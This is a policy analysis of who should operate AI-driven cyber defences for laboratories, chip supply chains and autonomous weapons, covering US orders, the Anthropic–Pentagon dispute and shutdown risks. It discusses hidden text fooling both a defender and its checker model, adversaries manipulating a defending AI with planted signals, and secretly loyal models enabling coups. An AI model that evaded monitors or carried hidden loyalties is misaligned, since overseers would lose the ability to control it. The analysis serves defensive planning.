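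**The defender and its checker can come from different suppliers.** The checker is a second model that reviews the defender's actions before they take effect. If it wrongly approves 5% of harmful actions, and its errors are unrelated to the defender's, five out of 100 get through. If the same hidden text fools both models, all 100 may get through. Using different suppliers makes shared weaknesses less likely but does not rule them out, and it gives a second company access to sensitive data. Checking 1,000 actions one after another, at ten seconds each, would take almost three hours, so operators may want to check only the more dangerous ones.

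### When isolating a server cuts off drones

Imagine operators control 40 armed drones in flight through one command server. A defending AI notices signs of an intrusion and estimates a 20% chance that an enemy controls the server. Ten drones are close to their targets and will continue their attacks if they lose contact, while the other 30 will return. Civilians have come near one of the ten targets, and the operators are about to cancel that attack. Moving the drones to a backup server would take five minutes.

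If the AI isolates the server immediately, nobody can cancel the attack, so one wrongful attack happens whether or not there is an intruder. If it leaves the server connected and there is no intruder, the operators cancel the attack in time. But an intruder could block the cancellation and might have a 25% chance of also sending eight drones to the wrong targets, which would bring the expected number of wrongful attacks to 1 + (0.25 × 8) = 3.

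The AI could also switch on a filter, built in separate hardware, that lets only abort commands pass from the server to the radio transmitter. An intruder could still block the abort commands but could not redirect any drones.

| Action during the five minutes | Wrongful attacks if there is no intruder | Wrongful attacks if there is an intruder | Expected number at a 20% chance of intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
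| Isolate the server | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leave it connected | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Allow only abort commands | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

With these made-up figures, isolating the server immediately is better than leaving it connected only if the chance of an intrusion is above one in three. The filter does best, but an intruder could use it to abort all 40 missions, and the operators could not give the drones new instructions until the transfer was complete.

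An enemy who knew that the AI isolated suspicious servers could plant convincing signs of an intrusion without breaking in. This could lead the AI to cut contact with every drone at once, whereas a jammer could affect only the drones within its range.

The AI may also fail to detect that drones are in the air, because a command server looks much like any other server on the network. Operators could mark the server before launch. Until the drones landed, the AI could then switch on the filter by itself but would need an officer's approval to isolate the server fully. The National Cyber Security Centre similarly advises organisations to make sure they can isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. For the drones, that means having a backup server ready with its own keys and, ideally, different software, because an intruder could otherwise exploit the same flaw in both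 servers.

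## Who would operate the defences

An AI-driven defence, like a backup command server, is only useful if somebody pays for it, maintains it and knows when to use it. Operating one involves four jobs. The supplier provides the model and can usually update or withdraw it. The operator runs the defence from day to day. The authoriser decides what it may do to live systems, for example whether it may disconnect a server without approval. The auditor checks whether it worked and stayed within its limits.

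| Role | Frontier laboratories | Chip makers and data centres | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Usually the laboratory itself | AI companies and security vendors | Defence contractors and AI companies |
| Operator | The laboratory's security staff | The owner's staff, or a security firm they hire | Military network staff and contractors |
| Authoriser | The laboratory's managers | Site managers, sometimes with the toolmaker's consent | Commanders, and officials who approve software |
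| Auditor | Firms the laboratory hires | Customers and private auditors | Military testers and the Government Accountability Office |

These are typical arrangements, and individual sites differ. An organisation that holds several roles can act faster, but fewer people are in a position to notice its mistakes. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had supplied the model, run and monitored the test, and decided that an early alert did not justify stopping it. Outside investigators became involved only after the attack.

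### What the US government has arranged

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

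The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that coordinates searches for software flaws, checks the findings and helps distribute patches. This could reduce the repair backlog, because several AI companies may otherwise search the same library and report the same flaws to its maintainers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, helps states and organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools.

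None of these agencies runs the defences of a laboratory or a chip factory. A second document, the security memorandum NSPM-11, goes a little further by directing the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help industry secure data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that this help could include shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support.

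The same analysts found some practical problems with the executive order. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027. Developers can decline to take part. An agency that collects details of many companies' models and flaws also becomes a target, because a thief could get from one break-in what would otherwise take dozens.

The NSA, an intelligence agency, leads the review of models. The National Law Review points out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which traditionally writes AI standards, has only a consultative role.

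### Who can use restricted models

The administration reportedly finished the framework for reviewing covered models in early August but refused to publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered. De Mooy reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. A company that fails to get access therefore cannot find out why and has no clear way to appeal.

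De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release. She objects to the lack of rules about when the 30 days start, who can extend them and what happens when they run out. She would keep the tests classified but publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, much as export rules for encryption have included public technical thresholds while the government's methods stayed secret.

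OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how the voluntary system has worked. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners. Press reports in July described the administration as having approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now effectively need permission to release their best models. The think tank, a strong critic of the president, concedes that another administration might have restricted such models too. According to Just Security, compulsory licensing would need a basis in existing law or a new law from Congress.

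Access rules could weaken the supply chain's defences, because some of its companies are foreign. ASML is Dutch, and TSMC is Taiwanese. Conner says it is unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If similar limits kept the best defensive models from foreign chip companies, American laboratories would depend on factories that were less well protected than they could be.

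### Owners who defend themselves

A laboratory knows its own network, can respond without asking anyone outside and loses heavily if it fails. These are good reasons for it to run its own defence. The difficulty, as Nevo argues, is that its own losses are only part of the harm. Suppose a theft would cost a laboratory $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and that a $500 million measure would lower the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The expected saving is

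0.10 × $2 billion = $200 million for the laboratory, and

0.10 × $22 billion = $2.2 billion for everybody, including the laboratory.

The measure is worth buying, but a laboratory that considers only its own finances will not buy it. The figures are invented, and a company with a valuable reputation might estimate a larger loss.

Gekker and colleagues conclude that states pose threats no single company can address. This matters most for SL5, where the assumed attacker can spend up to $1 billion. The experts they consulted ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the top priority, ahead of better sharing of intelligence and incident reports, and placed partnerships between government and laboratories sixth. Companies can't threaten a foreign state with retaliation, see classified intelligence unless the government shares it, or screen staff against government records. Feldman,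 Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, similarly want the US government to stop treating laboratory security as a private business decision.

Laboratories could also spend less of their own money on security if they expect the government to pay for it, so the government might reasonably require a basic level of security before helping.

### A government agency as the defender

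A government has classified intelligence, legal powers and a large budget, and an agency that protected every laboratory could recognise the same intruder in two of them. But its staff would know less about each network, and an intelligence agency also has reasons to leave some flaws unrepaired, because it can secretly exploit them. The WannaCry worm, which disrupted hospitals and stopped TSMC's factories in 2018, spread using an attack tool that had been published online and that Microsoft said had been stolen from the NSA.

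The incentives inside such an agency may be hard to change. The Australian newsletter geomastery argues that cyber security rewards people who find clever attacks and gives little credit to those who install patches and maintain old systems. It says Australia's signals-intelligence agency is unlikely to correct this, since the agency benefits from the current incentives. The newsletter calls for an owner with enough power to change what agencies and companies reward, and enough money to provide defence for small organisations that can't afford it.

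Leicht raises a broader objection about political power in *Locked Down*, which predicts that governments will take more control of frontier AI because private companies cannot give them firm guarantees. A company can promise that a theft is unlikely or would take time, but an intelligence official may want a stronger assurance. Each incident then justifies somewhat more government control. Leicht also thinks this control could last, because a government with the best AI could use it to monitor chips and rival developers.

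Leicht proposes limiting the risks by dividing power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outside bodies. This would cause delays, especially if two agencies must agree before either can disconnect an intruder. One way to avoid this is to divide control over policy, access and audits but leave urgent responses to a single team.

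Recent appointments fit his warning only partly. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as one of three vice chairs, but the other two lead civilian agencies. The force coordinates policy and makes recommendations but does not defend networks itself.

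### Companies that work under government authority

A government that hires companies gains access to technical skill it lacks, while its officials keep the right to decide what happens on live systems. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* explains that these opened the way for the companies' models to run on networks classified up to top secret. The agreements make the companies suppliers, but not necessarily operators of the Pentagon's defences.

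A presidential memorandum in the summer went further, although it concerns attack more than defence. It created a programme in which approved companies, under federal control, can spy on and disrupt foreign cyber criminals. Officials are to assume that a group is a permissible target unless intelligence agencies can clearly show that it is connected to a foreign government. The memorandum forbids operations likely to kill or seriously injure people.

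An AI agent acting with a government's authority could exceed its orders, and a foreign state could treat the result as an attack by the United States. Just Security therefore proposes testing each system on realistic simulated networks, requiring senior officials to approve it, providing a way to shut it down and keeping logs that nobody can alter. Congress would receive reports of any operation that exceeded its limits. These conditions are also sensible for a defending AI, particularly one that may enter another organisation's network to stop an attack.

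A contractor also makes money from the work, so it may recommend its own products or exaggerate a threat. The official who approves its plans may not understand them well enough to object. The government can reduce this problem by employing some experts who could run the system without the contractor, but these are the people it finds hardest to hire.

### Separate duties and outside auditors

Dividing the roles makes it harder for one organisation to hide its own failures. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to maintain internal controls, have an internal team check those controls and submit to outside audits. These commitments are voluntary, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking the law.

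*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would place independent examiners inside laboratories. It compares them with government staff who work in contractors' weapons plants and watch production. An examiner on site can catch problems that an annual visit would miss. A dangerous setting that only an annual audit would catch leaves the laboratory exposed for six months on average, if it is equally likely to appear at any time of year. But each examiner is also another insider with access to secrets.

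Auditors have interests of their own. *AI Security Priorities* recommends better protocols for auditing AI companies, and three of the people who wrote it work for Irregular, which sells audits and security tests to laboratories. RAND had people with no financial interest in the outcome review the paper, and told them about the conflict of interest. An auditor that a laboratory chooses and pays might also lose its next contract if it writes a harsh report. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and charge the laboratory a fee, though few firms may have the skills to do the audits.

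Audits are also slow. They can show afterwards that a defending AI had too many permissions, but somebody else has to stop it before it deletes a server.

### Britain, the European Union and China

In Britain, owners run most of their own defences. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, advises them. The AI Security Institute, which belongs to a separate, civilian department, tests models. LawAI reports that Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up a similar institute. These institutes examine what models can do, which is different from guarding the networks where companies keep them.

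The European Union relies more on legal duties. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in an earlier US rule. The Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes, so it leaves national governments to protect weapons.

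China gives the state a larger role in handling flaws. Since September 2021, companies have had to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, which may be before a patch exists. This lets officials coordinate repairs quickly, but it also gives them a list of flaws that could be useful for spying. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' increased use of zero-days. Microsoft was inferring this from outside, but an American clearinghouse that shared its findings with the NSA would face the same suspicion.

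Allies have good reason to share the work because the hardest steps in making a chip are spread across several countries. A flaw in a Dutch lithography machine could affect a Taiwanese factory and then an American laboratory. Allies could share warnings and test each other's equipment. Sharing model weights or lists of unrepaired flaws is riskier, since each additional member is another place they could be stolen from. A worldwide body would also include states that spy on each other, so it might be better at checking agreed standards than at running defences.

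### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about who should set the limits on military use of Anthropic's Claude models. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic asked for two exceptions in contract talks: fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable, and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose.

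On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions in court.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
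| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to two of the three judges |
| Result | Against the Pentagon in August | For the Pentagon in September |

The California judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, but her order still let the department stop buying Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). The appeals court rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process arguments, and held that the defence secretary's decision only had to be reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The judges accepted that a refusal during fighting could lead to deaths (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026).

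Anthropic asked the appeals court in October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish companies that refuse its demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 13 November, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that contractors using Claude faced legal risks and disruption. A week later Michael called Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the company's terms prevented use in weapons development and battlefield management, a much wider restriction than the two exceptions Anthropic described.

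A commander should not discover during a battle that a supplier objects to the mission, but a supplier that knows its model is unreliable has good reason to restrict its use. Before anyone relies on the model, the two sides could agree on those limits, and the contract could require the supplier to state which tasks the model will refuse.

Neither of Anthropic's exceptions concerned cyber defence. But the exclusion covers the company's products in general, so a contractor could lose Claude even if it used the model only to look for flaws in weapon software. In May, Michael himself had treated Mythos as a separate matter because it can find and patch flaws. Judging defensive uses separately would let a military reject a supplier's terms on weapons and still use the supplier's help to fix software flaws.

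### The June shutdown

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. The rule also covered foreign staff at Anthropic (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The company decided it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days.

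The order came after security researchers at Amazon claimed to have found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary, and the government acted within about a day. Rasser says it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked the claim. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. In terms of the four roles, officials authorised a drastic response before an auditor had established what was wrong.

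The order's legal basis was also uncertain. American export law clearly applies when a company sends software abroad, but a foreign customer who uses a model on an American server never receives the software. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

Having owners defend themselves would not have avoided this problem. A bank with its own security team could still have lost the model the team relied on. Read literally, the order would even have prevented a foreign engineer at Anthropic from using the company's own models to defend it. A foreign chip maker would have been in the same position, with no vote in the country that made the decision.

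Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that reviews AI security problems and can order proportionate responses. If a weakness affected only one kind of request, for example, the agency might block those requests while approved security teams kept their access. He acknowledges that companies might capture such an agency or politicians misuse it, but thinks both dangers already exist when officials act on one company's word about another.

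### What happens when the model is gone

Losing a defending model for 18 days could leave people with more work than they can do. On the network imagined earlier, AI left analysts only about ten of 1,000 false alerts a day, or 180 over 18 days. Without the AI they face

1,000 × 18 = 18,000.

If an analyst can check 50 alerts a day, the organisation suddenly needs 20 analysts for work that one could previously do in an hour or two a day. It could check only the most worrying alerts, but an intruder who knew about the shutdown would have good reason to attack during it.

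A second supplier helps if the two fail for different reasons. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of an interruption in a given year. The chance that both have one is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

But a government order could stop both models at once. If there is also a 2% chance of an order that covers every American frontier model, the total chance of losing both rises to about 2.2%, nearly all of it from the order. A foreign model would avoid this shared risk. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model after American ones refused to help, but a weapons maker could hardly do the same.

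If a customer runs a copy of the model on its own computers, the supplier can't switch it off remotely. In its court case, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivering it. The appeals court still thought it significant that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. A customer who refuses updates keeps control of the model, but the model becomes outdated, and every extra copy of the weights is another that could be stolen. A legal ban may also apply to a local copy, even if it works perfectly.

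Even a customer that wants to stop using a model needs time to do so. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. Contracts should therefore include a transition period and regular exercises in which staff work without the AI. Engineers of autonomous weapons should assume that any remote model may be unavailable and build essential protections into the weapon itself.

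### The risk of a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that whoever controls military AI might use it against their own country. Someone who wants to seize power by force has always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. If machines did most of the work of armies and governments, a small group might no longer need so many people to cooperate.

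Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A leader could openly have AI systems built to put the leader's orders above the law. Someone at an AI developer could give its models a secret loyalty, which those models might pass on to later models they help build. Or a small group could have sole access to extremely capable AI and use it to plan a coup or hack other people's weapons. The plotters might not need to control the whole military, since small forces have succeeded in past coups when other units did not intervene.

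A defending AI could give plotters the access they need. If it can install software on every drone, someone who controls it can change whose orders the drones follow. The supplier, the operator and the authoriser could each misuse this power, and an auditor who works for any of them may be unwilling to report misuse.

The argument is convincing for a future military with many autonomous weapons but weaker for today's, because people still refuel, repair and arm the machines and can refuse to do so. A group that captures the capital also needs courts, banks and local officials to follow its orders, although Davidson and colleagues expect AI to replace some of them too. Secret loyalties are harder to implant than simple triggers, but auditors struggle to find a secret loyalty without knowing whom it serves.

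One remedy is to build military AI that refuses to help with a coup. But a weapon that can refuse an illegal order may wrongly refuse a legal one, which is the problem at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute. An enemy might also try to convince the weapon that its legitimate commander is a traitor. The designers would have to decide who determines what is legal, preferably before a crisis and with more than one branch of government involved.

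Using several suppliers makes it harder for one company to control the entire force. Suppose each has an independent 2% chance of being compromised.

| | One supplier | Five suppliers with equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that some weapons are compromised | 2% | 9.6% |
| Chance that most weapons are compromised | 2% | 0.008% |

An army that buys its weapons from five suppliers instead of one is more likely to have a problem with some of them, but far less likely to lose most of them at once. This benefit largely disappears if all five suppliers build on the same AI model, or if one defending AI can update all of the weapons.

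### What divides the positions

The most immediate disagreement is over legal authority. People who consider foreign theft the greatest danger tend to want the government to act now with whatever powers it has. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* prefers a narrow power to shut down models, with a clear threshold and a requirement that the government defend its use before a judge. A draft from Anthropic sets the threshold at a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Such a threshold would limit abuse of the power, but it might be met too late to help with stolen weights, since theft itself does no physical damage.

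New legislation would need either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks members of both parties might support requiring companies to fix their security before training more powerful models. Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

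Expertise is less disputed, because no single group has all of it. Laboratory staff know their own systems, intelligence officers know the attackers, and factory engineers know which machines they can safely stop. The practical dispute is over who should be in charge when they work together. Staging attacks on the same network with different groups in charge would give better evidence than comparing the organisations' reputations.

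Every possible operator also has a conflict of interest. A laboratory wants to release its next model, an intelligence agency may want to keep a flaw secret for its own use, and an auditor wants more customers. Supporters of divided duties hope the organisations will check each other. Critics expect delays and arguments over blame, especially in an emergency for which several organisations share responsibility.

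The positions also differ on continuity. A government worried about misuse wants to be able to turn a model off, while a hospital or chip factory that depends on the same model needs it to stay on. Proportionate remedies would help with most incidents, but not if the defending model were secretly working for an attacker. Somebody would then have to shut it down everywhere and accept the loss of protection.

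**Accountability** depends on whether the person who approved an action also has to answer for it. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports Clayton as saying that developers are responsible when their products hack other people's websites. His task force is considering compulsory incident reports, and its recommendations are due around the beginning of February 2027. Blame is harder to assign when a defending AI stops a water plant while following rules that a government wrote, a company implemented and the plant's manager accepted. *geomastery* would make the Australian government pay in such cases, since small organisations did not choose the risk and cannot price it. That seems fair when the government imposes the system. A laboratory that chooses its own defender and sets its permissions has a much weaker claim to have somebody else pay for its mistakes.
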